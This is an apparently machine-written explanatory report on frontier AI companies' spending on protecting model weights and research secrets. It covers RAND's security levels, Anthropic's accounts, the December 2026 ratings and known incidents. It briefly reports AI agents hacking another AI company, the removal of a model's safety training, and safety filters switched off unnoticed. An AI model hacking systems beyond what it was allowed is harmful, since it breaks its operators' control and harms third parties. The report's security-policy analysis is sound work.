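# Do AI companies spend enough on their own security, and is there a case for outside investment?

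## What are AI companies protecting, and what would count as spending enough?

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. They hold files and research secrets that criminals and foreign intelligence services want to steal. Some donors and government officials expect the companies to spend too little on guarding them. Sceptics expect the companies to provide most of the protection out of self-interest, since a firm whose value depends on its models has strong reasons to guard them.

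In *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, Abbey Chaver of the funder Coefficient Giving, writing in a personal capacity, considers protecting AI systems from human attackers highly neglected. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks governments should require the companies to do much more, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). The opposing view is most common among the companies, their lobbyists and politicians who favour light regulation. Arnold (2025) reports that view but rejects it in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*.

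The fairest short statement of both positions comes from Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*. For the sceptics, they note that several developers have published security commitments voluntarily and that many have the money and expertise to act on them. Against that, companies in a race may treat security as a cost that slows them down, and a company that believes its rivals are skimping has less reason to spend. (Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, helped to pay for this research. RAND, the American research organisation that published it, says that donors have no influence over its findings.)

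In this dispute, security means protecting an AI company's own systems and assets. It excludes the cyber-defence products that AI companies sell to customers and the work of making models behave well, such as training them to refuse dangerous requests.

### What a thief can take

The most obvious thing AI companies have to protect is their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that hold a model's abilities. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains that a developer needs computing power, data and unpublished methods to produce the weights, while someone who steals them skips that work. The thief needs only enough computing power to run the model and a description of its architecture (the arrangement of its parts), which may be possible to work out from the weights.

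RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with a running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that rate, the money spent training GPT-4 would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens. Those figures are now out of date, and ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) puts the investment behind the most powerful models in the billions of dollars, which makes them more attractive to steal.

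A thief can also run the model without the developer's safeguards. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team, described how his research group removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars.

Model weights lose value over time. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, points out that once somebody has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall as hardware improves and knowledge spreads. Better methods are one part of this. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023, they halved the computing power a language model needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, a capability that takes $1 billion of computing today would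 take about $125 million in two years. Sytsma concludes that export controls provide only a limited delay, and the same seems to apply to securing weights. The value of that security then depends on how much the delay is worth, and to whom.

Algorithmic secrets, the other thing worth stealing, are unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models better. Stolen weights give a thief a working model at once, whereas a stolen secret gives the thief a better way to build models and remains useful with each new generation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to improve it. A spy who had obtained it before publication would have had no model to run, but could have used it to improve every language model trained afterwards. Using a secret requires chips, data and engineers, so a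 state or a rival company gains far more from it than a criminal gang does, unless the gang can find a buyer.

Secrets are also harder to protect than a file of model weights. The weights' large size helps the defender. If a company capped the traffic leaving its weight servers at one megabyte a second, copying out a two-terabyte file would take about 23 days. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether such caps work and whether they are tolerable in normal use. Most staff can also do their jobs without reading the raw file. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, grants that stopping sophisticated state attackers is extremely hard but still considers weights a good target for protection (*Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*).

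An algorithmic secret may be only a few lines long. It sits in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and researchers cannot work without it. Experts at a RAND workshop thought that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, which underlies modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 routes to such secrets. Six are new to their list because ideas can leak in ways that files cannot, such as when someone reads over a researcher's shoulder or coaxes them into talking. Their main remedy is to divide knowledge into compartments so that few people hold all of it. The most extreme version would ask a lot of a research company, including travel restrictions and on-site living quarters.

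### RAND's five levels

Whether protection is good enough depends on who is attacking. RAND's 2024 report therefore sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and defines a security level for each, from SL1 to SL5.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try every target at random | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
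| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy opportunity | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but starts with access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking and spying agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state infrastructure |
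| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states put first | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus infrastructure built over decades |

SL1 is roughly what a careful firm gets from modern cloud services and ordinary good practice, such as logins that need more than a password. At SL2, the company keeps weights on servers and off laptops, and pays outsiders to test its defences. But it has done little about the insider threat, the risk that an employee or contractor steals or leaks the weights, willingly or under pressure. SL3 addresses this threat by letting authorised staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and by making a thief defeat two independent layers of defence.

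Above SL3 the attacker is a state, and a company needs different kinds of defenses. At SL4 it stops relying on ordinary software at critical points and builds its limits into hardware. It also vets its investors, runs four independent layers of security and puts preventing leaks ahead of its other goals. SL5 requires eight layers, and the weights are kept on an isolated network except in production use. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security agencies. Even SL5 does not guarantee protection, since RAND defines it as a system that one could plausibly claim would stop most top-priority operations. OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

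The levels are based on a list of 38 attack routes in nine categories. The routes include tricking an employee out of a password, bribery, tampering with suppliers' equipment, an armed break-in and a military takeover. Experts estimated how feasible each route is for each class of attacker. For example, RAND (2024) says in the press release for the report that an amateur might have a less than 20% chance of discovering and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that a model runs on, while the most capable state might have a more than 80% chance.

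Those percentages describe a single operation against an average technology company with SL1 defences, and "success" means getting closer to the weights, which can fall well short of stealing them. But attackers can try again. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is about two in three. RAND also thinks its estimates may be too low for states, because most state operations never become public.

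The scale measures protection, which does not reliably increase with spending. RAND stresses that extra spending against one category of attack does not make up for a weakness in another, so a company could double its budget for software defences and remain vulnerable to a bribed engineer. Some costs also never appear in a security budget. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of employees to security work, its spokesperson said in ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, a Hebrew news report of December 2026. Such a delay may well cost more than the equipment. The levels also do not settle how much protection a company ought to have, and RAND is explicit that they only connect security measures with the results to expect from them.

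### Three meanings of "enough"

People who argue about whether AI companies spend enough on security often use different tests. One test is the company's own profit. By this test, a company spends enough when another dollar on security would save it less than a dollar in expected losses. This level of spending is called the private optimum. A second test counts the harm to everyone, including people who have no dealings with the company, and the best level of spending by this test is the social optimum. Underinvestment means spending below the social optimum, even if the company is at its private optimum. A third test is whether the defences would stop a particular attacker, and RAND's levels help to answer that kind of question.

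A company can pass the profit test and fail both of the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer at SL3 is considering a $400 million programme to reach SL4, which would cut the chance that a state steals its weights from 10% to 5%. A theft would cost the company $4 billion in lost business and do $20 billion of harm to other people. The programme would save the company 5% of $4 billion, or $200 million, which is less than its price, so the company sensibly declines. Counting the harm to others as well, the programme would save 5% of $24 billion, or $1.2 billion, which is three times its price. The company stays at SL3, which should stop a crime syndicate but not a determined foreign intelligence agency.

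Ladish judged the real companies similarly in the 2024 talk, accepting that they had incentives to protect weights, perhaps strong enough for SL3 and in some cases SL4, but denying that those incentives would get any of them to SL5. RAND says, relatedly, that security frameworks that let each organisation set its own requirements are reasonable where the organisation is responsible mainly for its own economic well-being, but a problem where its failures would hurt society at large.

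A company can fall short of SL5, though, without underinvesting. If the last step costs more than the harm it prevents, society is better off without it, and a top-priority state operation will probably get through. Showing that the companies could not stop China therefore does not show that they spend too little, which would also require an estimate of harm and cost. The sceptics' argument from self-interest is also incomplete, because it addresses the profit test but not how closely a company's losses track everyone else's.

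### Outside investment

Outside investment means money or effort for AI companies' security that comes from donors, governments, industry bodies or investors in security firms. Little of it has to be paid directly to the developer, since it can fund research, testing or tools that the developer then uses. RAND's scale is an example of such research, and Chaver notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all refer to it in their safety policies.

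The donor Coefficient Giving committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It gives no separate figure for security, so it is hard to tell how much goes to protecting weights. Governments can contribute things that are hard to buy. Mitch and colleagues list shared intelligence, government teams that test defences by attacking them, and access to official vetting of staff.

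The industry body is the Frontier Model Forum. It manages the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up with several philanthropies and which supports research on safety and security (Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*). Investors can also back start-ups, such as Irregular, that develop security technology. Chaver likes this route but sees a limit, because a start-up has to sell what customers want now, which can be far from SL5.

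The case for outside investment depends on how far companies' security efforts fall short of the social optimum and whether outside money would close that gap. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* (2026), an essay addressed partly to funders, warns that paying for work close to what AI companies already have reason to do may often achieve little. It adds that their commercial reasons to invest in security grew much stronger after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026.

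In the invented example, if an outsider covered a little over $200 million of the $400 million programme, it would be worth the company's while to pay the rest, and society would gain far more than the subsidy cost. If the company had been going to buy the programme anyway, the subsidy would have gone to its shareholders without making the weights any safer.

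## How much do AI companies spend on security?

No frontier AI developer appears to publish a security budget. Anthropic is the easiest to estimate, because it had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Based on those accounts and some guesswork, it seems to spend between $0.2 billion and $2.4 billion a year on security, or 0.3% to 3.5% of revenue. The range is wide mainly because outsiders do not know how much extra Anthropic pays for secure computing hardware.

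### What Anthropic's accounts disclose

Anthropic filed its *S-1*, a 335-page prospectus, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 26 October 2026. A week later, its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added third-quarter results and a total for long-term commitments, which the company had left blank in the first filing, as National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) explains. Reporters and commentators have taken from these documents what Anthropic spends on computing and how many people it employs. None of the accounts named below gives a figure for security spending or security staff numbers.

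Anthropic's annual reports may not show how much it spends on security. SEC rules from 2023 require listed companies to describe in their annual reports how they manage cyber risk and how the board oversees it, but not to disclose what they spend.

Security spending is probably spread over several lines of a company's accounts. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) lists the three main ones for Anthropic: cost of revenue (the cost of running its Claude models for paying customers), research and development, and sales and marketing. The salary of an engineer who secures the training clusters most likely counts as research and development, and protection for the servers that answer customers as cost of revenue. Companies usually put the staff who protect offices and employee laptops under general administration. The fences and guards at a rented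 data centre are included in the price of the computing, so they aren't listed separately.

Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025 were $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for computing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). The remaining $5.32 billion is an upper limit on what the company spent on security outside the computing bill, because it also covered salaries, marketing and all other expenses.

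For the third quarter of 2026, the same calculation starts from revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, which imply costs of about $17.5 billion (Financial Express, *Anthropic revised S-1*, 2026). The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that $9.9 billion of this went to computing and infrastructure and $2 billion to a donation-matching programme. That leaves about $5.6 billion, of which even a very large security team could be only a small part.

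Anthropic discloses more about the security threats it faces than about what it spends to counter them. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company warns investors in its prospectus about state hackers, insiders, people who take jobs there under false identities, and employees whom outsiders pressure into sharing data. Defending against such people takes background checks, investigators and lawyers as well as software, and a company may well pay for the first three out of its recruitment or legal budget rather than its security budget.

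Anthropic has plenty of money, though it has committed a lot of it. At the end of June 2026 it held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to a reading of the prospectus in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that the company earned more than $1 billion in interest in the first half of the year. Its share sale in November raised $81 billion, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, although some of that went to existing shareholders if they sold shares as planned.

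Anthropic has $131.7 billion in hand but commitments of $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing. The Tribune reports that about half of those commitments fall due before December 2030. Growth also slowed in the third quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). More spending on security would therefore compete with chips for the same cash.

### Staff and stated commitments

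Ladish said in his 2024 talk that Anthropic's security team had grown from two part-timers to a few dozen people. In October 2024, the company promised to build an in-house security team, which must mean an expansion if Ladish's account is right. It also promised an executive risk council and sweeps of its offices for hidden devices. It later confirmed that it had built the team and the council, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*.

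Financial Express reports that the company's total headcount rose by about 170% in the year to September 2026, to roughly 5,300. If the security team had 40 people before that year began and grew only as fast as the company, it would now have a little over 100.

Anthropic once put safety work at 6% of its computing power, according to Business Today's *‘Resist shutdown, conceal info’*. If that share still held in the first half of 2026, safety work would have accounted for about $540 million of the company's $8.95 billion computing bill. But most of that work is about how models behave, so these figures don't show how much Anthropic spends on security.

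OpenAI's finances are harder to see. It filed confidentially for a share sale in June 2026 and has since delayed the listing to 2027, so it has no public prospectus, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). However, its audited accounts for 2025 leaked. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that they show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, with close to half of those costs paid to Microsoft. The payments to Microsoft must cover some of OpenAI's physical and cloud security.

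OpenAI's publications about its security programme mostly list measures and give few costs. One exception is the reward it pays to outsiders who report serious flaws in its systems. In March 2025 it raised the maximum reward from $20,000 to $100,000, which is still a tiny amount compared with $34 billion.

Google and Microsoft have announced much larger sums. At a White House meeting in August 2021, Google pledged $10 billion for cybersecurity over five years and Microsoft pledged $20 billion, or about $2 billion and $4 billion a year. These pledges are weak evidence of what either company spends on securing AI models. They covered the security of products and of software that other people use, and the companies made them more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Neither pledge included a separate amount for protecting model weights.

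SpaceX, which has an AI division, also has a public prospectus because it listed in June 2026. The prospectus devotes 38 pages to risks, compared with 93 in Anthropic's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Page counts are weak evidence, and a total for SpaceX's security spending would include its rockets and satellites.

### The November 2026 delay as spending

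Anthropic's most expensive security measure of 2026 may be its decision to delay pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published on 30 November. He also writes there that the company has at many points given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

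Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic moved the start date for its next AI model from November to January. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. The extra time was for better protection of model weights and for alignment, which means getting models to act in line with human values.

Anthropic had also reassigned dozens of technical employees, mostly from teams that train and run its models, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Their new work covers alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Mathur doesn't say how many went to each, so the number who went to security could be 20 or 90. The moves may not have added anything to the payroll, but they took these people away from research they would otherwise have done.

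Some of the other measures are closer to ordinary security spending. Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and it plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets.

In October, Anthropic similarly told investors in its prospectus that it had delayed pre-training a new model by more than a month to improve its defences against the theft of weights and intellectual property, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). This may well be the same delay, so adding the two together could count it twice. Anthropic also warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

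The disclosure in Anthropic's prospectus is better evidence than Amodei's essay that the delay was real and that theft was a main reason for it, because a company can be sued for misleading its investors. In the essay, Amodei argues for laws that would slow the whole industry, which gives him a reason to stress how much Anthropic has sacrificed. A prospectus gives a company the opposite incentive, and thezvi thinks Anthropic used it to play down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

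Amodei acknowledged that holding back models had led to "costly delays", according to TVN24's *Anthropic wstrzymuje premiery nowych modeli AI*, a Polish news report that gives no sum. The effect on sales can be roughly estimated from third-quarter revenue, which works out at about $1.3 billion a week. If the next model would raise revenue by 10%, each week's delay puts off about $130 million of sales, and a six-week delay puts off about $0.8 billion. If it would raise revenue by 30%, a six-week delay puts off about $2.3 billion.

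The true loss could be lower, because some of these sales will still happen later. Anthropic can also keep the chips busy in the meantime, since customer demand exceeds its computing power. But the loss could also be higher. Amodei said the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so a customer who leaves during the delay may not come back. Only some of the cost counts as security spending, because the delay was partly for alignment. Even so, the six-week delay could plausibly cost as much as a year of Anthropic's other security measures.

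### An estimate for Anthropic

The estimate below leaves out the delay and covers what Anthropic would pay in a year at its pace in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, its annual revenue is about $67.8 billion and its computing bill is about $39.6 billion. The assumptions in the table are guesses that Anthropic has not confirmed.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Security staff | 150 | 600 |
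| Yearly cost per person | $0.5 million | $1.5 million |
| **Staff cost** | $75 million | $900 million |
| **Tools, outside testers and contractors** | $50 million | $300 million |
| Extra cost of secure hardware, as a share of the computing bill | 0.25% | 3% |
| **Extra cost of secure hardware** | $100 million | $1.19 billion |
| **Total** | **about $225 million** | **about $2.4 billion** |
| Share of revenue | 0.3% | 3.5% |
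| Share of computing cost | 0.6% | 6% |

The low staff number is just under 3% of the workforce, which allows for the security team having grown slightly faster than the company. The high number, about 11%, would include many engineers who build secure systems but don't have "security" in their job titles, and some of the people who moved in November.

The cost per person includes pay, shares and overheads, and can be checked against the 2025 accounts. Anthropic had about 2,000 staff in September 2025 and spent $5.32 billion outside computing that year, or about $2.7 million per employee. Much of that money didn't go on staff, so $1.5 million is a generous figure for an average security employee. There is no similar check for tools and outside help.

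"Secure hardware" here means the added cost of restricted clusters, which comes from isolated networks, special equipment, and protections that slow down work. The 3% in the high case would result if a fifth of Anthropic's computing ran in such clusters and cost 15% more there.

The hardware share also affects the estimate more than any other assumption. Starting from the low case, raising only the hardware share to 3% adds about $1.1 billion. Raising only the number of staff to its high figure adds $225 million, compared with $150 million for the cost per person and $250 million for the tools budget. Raising both the number of staff and the cost per person adds $825 million, which is still less than the effect of hardware. A leaked headcount for the security team would therefore narrow the estimate less than knowing the hardware share would.

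Spending on hardware could also push the total above the high case. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least two-thirds of Anthropic's computing in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. If Anthropic moved all of that computing into restricted clusters and paid 15% more for it, it would spend about $3.9 billion more a year. Amodei has announced only that more research will move, without saying how much.

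All of these sums are small compared with what Anthropic pays for computing. *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the company's contracts with SpaceX will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which is more than the high estimate for a whole year of security. At the pace of early 2026, a year's interest on Anthropic's cash would be almost nine times the low estimate and would cover most of the high estimate.

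### Why a security budget can mislead

Even if Anthropic published a figure for its security spending, it would be hard to compare with other developers' figures. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that Anthropic relies on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom for its computing infrastructure. When Google hires guards for a data centre that Anthropic uses, the guards protect Anthropic's weights and many other customers' data, and Anthropic pays its share through the price of computing. Google DeepMind can use its parent company's data centres, so the same guards would be part of Google's own security costs. The two developers could therefore be equally well protected but report very different security budgets.

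Much security work also looks like ordinary engineering. Mathur reports that Anthropic is replacing outside software that its systems depend on with versions it develops itself, using Claude to speed up the work. This is meant to give attackers fewer ways in through other people's code, but to an accountant it would look like ordinary software development. So would the extra week a researcher spends making a training system work without giving everyone access to the weights.

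AI is also changing how much a given level of security costs. Amodei said that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that AI was finding problems on a similar scale across the industry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that finding and fixing an issue used to take $5,000 of an engineer's time and now takes $500. Fixing 18,000 issues would then cost $9 million instead of $90 million, and a company could cut that part of its budget by 90% without becoming less safe. The number of issues fixed is also an imperfect measure of security, because one flaw that gives access to the model weights matters more than thousands of trivial ones, and Mathur does not report how serious these issues were.

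Percentages can also mislead when a company grows this fast. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose about 14-fold, while its computing costs rose less than fourfold and so fell from 201% of revenue to 55%, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If it had increased security spending fivefold over that time, that spending would have fallen by almost two-thirds as a share of revenue but risen by 30% relative to computing costs. Computing cost seems the better yardstick for the protection of weights, since that work grows with the number of machines that hold them, not with subscription prices.

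AI companies spend some of their security money on reassuring customers. Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) records that Anthropic has had an entry since October 2025 in a public register for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems responsibly. Large customers often want certificates for standards like this before they buy, and more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. The audits and paperwork help a company sell and may improve its habits, but they do much less to keep out a state attacker. A company could still reasonably count their cost as security spending.

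## How well protected are the leading companies?

OpenAI and Anthropic can probably keep most criminals away from their model weights, but probably not a determined state or an employee with the right access. The main evidence is a Financial Times story of December 2026, which relies on anonymous sources, and Anthropic's own reports, which describe its defences much as the story does. There is much less evidence about the other developers. Thieves have taken research secrets from AI companies, but there seems to be no publicly confirmed theft of weights from inside a frontier developer.

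### The December 2026 assessments

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the middle step of RAND's scale. Its sources for the rating were two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the story, as Daily Sabah notes. Neither Daily Sabah nor the other news reports cited below identify the assessors or give a date or method. The rating would deserve far more trust if the assessors spent months attacking live systems than if they read the companies' policies and interviewed a few managers.

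One expert willing to be named, Brianna Rosen, said the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to The Free Press Journal. Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, considers that well below what it takes to stop a state as capable as China. She is now research director at an AI policy institute, according to udn's Chinese-language report, *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高*. It is unclear whether she reached her view separately or drew on the same assessments, so her statement may not be independent evidence.

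Rosen said a higher level of security would require isolated systems, tighter control of suppliers and less access for employees, all of which would slow the companies down. She also wants the US government to share classified threat assessments and its expertise. Neuberger, who once ran intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, said the companies "could do a lot more" and wants governments to require them to.

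Neither company seems to have disputed the rating. Anthropic replied that countering advanced state attackers required more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models was a national security matter on which government and industry had to cooperate. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools, according to Protothema. In a joint statement about weaknesses their unreleased models had found in widely used cryptography, the two companies said they had tightened security around their most capable models, but did not say by how much.

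### Anthropic's account of its own defences

Anthropic has published more detail than it gave the newspaper. Its *Risk Report*, published every few months, covers the dangers its models might pose, including what could happen if someone stole them. The company protects its more capable models under a standard it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which is different from RAND's similarly named SL3.

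The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides possible thieves into those the standard should stop and those outside its scope. The table lists them with the closest level on RAND's scale, which is only an approximate match.

| Possible thief | Does ASL-3 aim to stop them? | Closest RAND level |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups, politically motivated hackers, corporate spies | Yes, most of them | SL2 to SL3 |
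| Insiders with no access to systems that process weights | Yes | SL3 |
| Insiders who have such access or can request it | No | SL3 |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing | No | SL4 |
| State programmes that target Anthropic specifically | No | SL4 to SL5 |

The third row matters most for the rating. Anthropic calls these people "sophisticated insiders", but its definition depends on their access, not their skill. An ordinary engineer who works with the weights every day would count, and so, it seems, would a cloud provider's technician with similar access. SL3 covers insiders, so a company that meets its other requirements but can't promise to stop people with this access is just below SL3, which is where the Financial Times' sources put Anthropic. Anthropic's own account supports the rating better than the anonymous sources do, because Anthropic had published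 it ten months earlier and had little reason to understate its security.

Anthropic has some defenses even against the attackers it leaves out of scope. It requires a second employee to approve access to weights, limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems, and makes staff with special privileges log in again every hour. These measures would hinder a dishonest engineer, and perhaps a spy, but the company doesn't claim they would be enough. It wrote that defending against such people would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved".

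The February edition also includes a standard that Anthropic recommends to the whole industry and believes it meets itself. The standard applies to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. The developer should be able to argue strongly that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products or stealing its weights. For the weights, this probably means precautions against opportunistic theft, so a developer could meet the standard without being able to keep out a foreign intelligence agency. Anthropic thinks it unlikely that a thief would circulate a stolen model widely without the company noticing and acting. It therefore believes that theft by a state would not easily lead to a small group making a weapon, though this reasoning barely addresses what the state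 itself might do with the model.

In August, Anthropic published a second edition of its risk report, covering events up to 15 July. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page document, it still left sophisticated insiders and advanced state attackers out of scope. Anthropic added that no frontier developer could currently stop them. It may well be right, but it can't inspect its rivals' systems, and the claim makes its own shortfall look normal. The August edition also lists ten security measures. Six have caveats, but Anthropic removed these from the public version without showing which measures they applied to, so an outsider can't tell whether the gaps are small or serious.

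Anthropic also expects protecting its models to get harder. Its computing is spreading across more providers, some with better security than others, and attackers' abilities are growing faster than defences as models improve. A rival can also learn a lot from a model through distillation, which means collecting its answers and training another model on them. As developers make distillation more difficult and check their customers more carefully, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

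### Other developers

In its reply, as Protothema reports it, OpenAI doesn't say which attackers it expects to stop, so the reply can't be compared with Anthropic's list. A company at either SL3 or SL4 could truthfully claim "several layers of protection".

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends security levels based on RAND's scale for models that reach particular dangerous capabilities. These levels, such as SL3 or SL4, are targets, and the framework doesn't show that Google has reached them. The Financial Times story, as retold elsewhere, gives no rating for Google. Google has run enormous data centres for decades and may well be better protected than the two younger companies, but if Anthropic's claim about the whole industry is correct, Google can't stop top state attackers either.

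xAI, which is now SpaceX's AI division, made a claim much like Anthropic's in its 2025 risk management framework. It said that it had put in place security sufficient to prevent a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. That is a strong claim from a young company, and it covers all such attackers where Anthropic claims to stop only most of them. It deserves less confidence without a list of exclusions or an outside test. Meta is a special case because it has published the weights of many of its models for anyone to download. For those models there is nothing left to steal, though the question remains for any that it keeps private.

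### Has protection improved since 2024?

Ladish, the former member of Anthropic's security team, put the leading companies between SL2 and SL3 in his 2024 talk. The December 2026 rating is at or just below SL3. If both ratings are accurate, the companies have moved up by less than one level in two years, and possibly not at all. That puts them at the bottom of the range Ladish thought they might reach through their own incentives.

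Comparing the two estimates is risky, though, because different people made them, perhaps with different amounts of access, and a company near a boundary could easily land on either side of it. The scale is also coarse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that SL4 requires 40 separate measures. A company that had finished 10 of them in 2024 and 35 in 2026 would be rated SL3 in both years.

RAND's levels are tied to attackers' budgets, and AI now lets attackers do more with the same budget. A company that kept its 2024 defences would now rank lower on the scale, so staying near SL3 may have taken a lot of work.

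In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began directing a company-wide effort to harden its systems, and this work took priority over research where necessary. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. One reason was that Mythos, a new model, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Another was that staff had begun to use a large number of AI agents internally.

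Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features. Some researchers also moved from model training to security and safeguards. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Among other things, the company cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

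If the 150 engineers spent three months on this, their time cost between $19 million and $56 million. This assumes each engineer costs between $0.5 million and $1.5 million a year, the range used above to estimate Anthropic's security budget. Only part of their time went to security. Pausing the features may have cost more, but the company gives no figure for that.

Some of these improvements clearly make theft harder. When fewer accounts have standing access, for example, attackers have fewer people to bribe or impersonate. Anthropic is probably harder to steal from than it was in 2024. But the August edition of the risk report, which covers the period when most of the work took place, still doesn't claim protection against the broad groups of attackers that the February edition left out.

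There is less evidence about OpenAI. The joint statement with Anthropic and the reply to the Financial Times both describe security efforts, but neither gives a measure that an outsider could compare with 2024.

### Known incidents

In the clearest confirmed case, a US federal jury in January 2026 convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the computing systems on which Google trains its AI models. Google is one of the most experienced security companies in the world, but according to prosecutors, the engineer began copying files in 2022 and continued for about a year. Google did not find out until late 2023 at the earliest.

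OpenAI has also lost secrets. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into the company's internal messages in early 2023 and taken details of its technology, but had not got into the systems where it builds its models. OpenAI had told its staff about the breach but not the public. In October 2026, prosecutors charged an OpenAI employee in a case involving a recording device. The charge is an allegation and doesn't establish that any secret left the company.

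In March 2023, days after Meta began sharing the weights of its first Llama model with approved researchers, somebody posted them online. Someone on the approved list, or someone close to them, had breached the terms, so the leak is little evidence of how well Meta protects what it doesn't share. The December story contains no evidence that Chinese hackers stole the two companies' models, as ynet notes.

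In April 2026 Anthropic learned that contractors at firms that label data for it had gained unauthorised access to several of its models. One was Mythos Preview, then one of the most capable models anywhere, which the contractors could use for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of hearing about it. According to ai.rud.is, the contractors took no weights and saw no customer data. Unauthorised use of a model is much less serious than theft of its weights, because the company can cut off access. But the contractors had no state backing, and the attackers that Anthropic can't promise to stop have far greater means.

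The same month, the company found a second problem, which did not involve theft but bears on how well it notices its own failures. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's filters against help with biological weapons had been off for eleven months on the platforms where outside contractors rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had used those platforms. The setting that turned off the filters had also turned off the records that would have revealed the problem.

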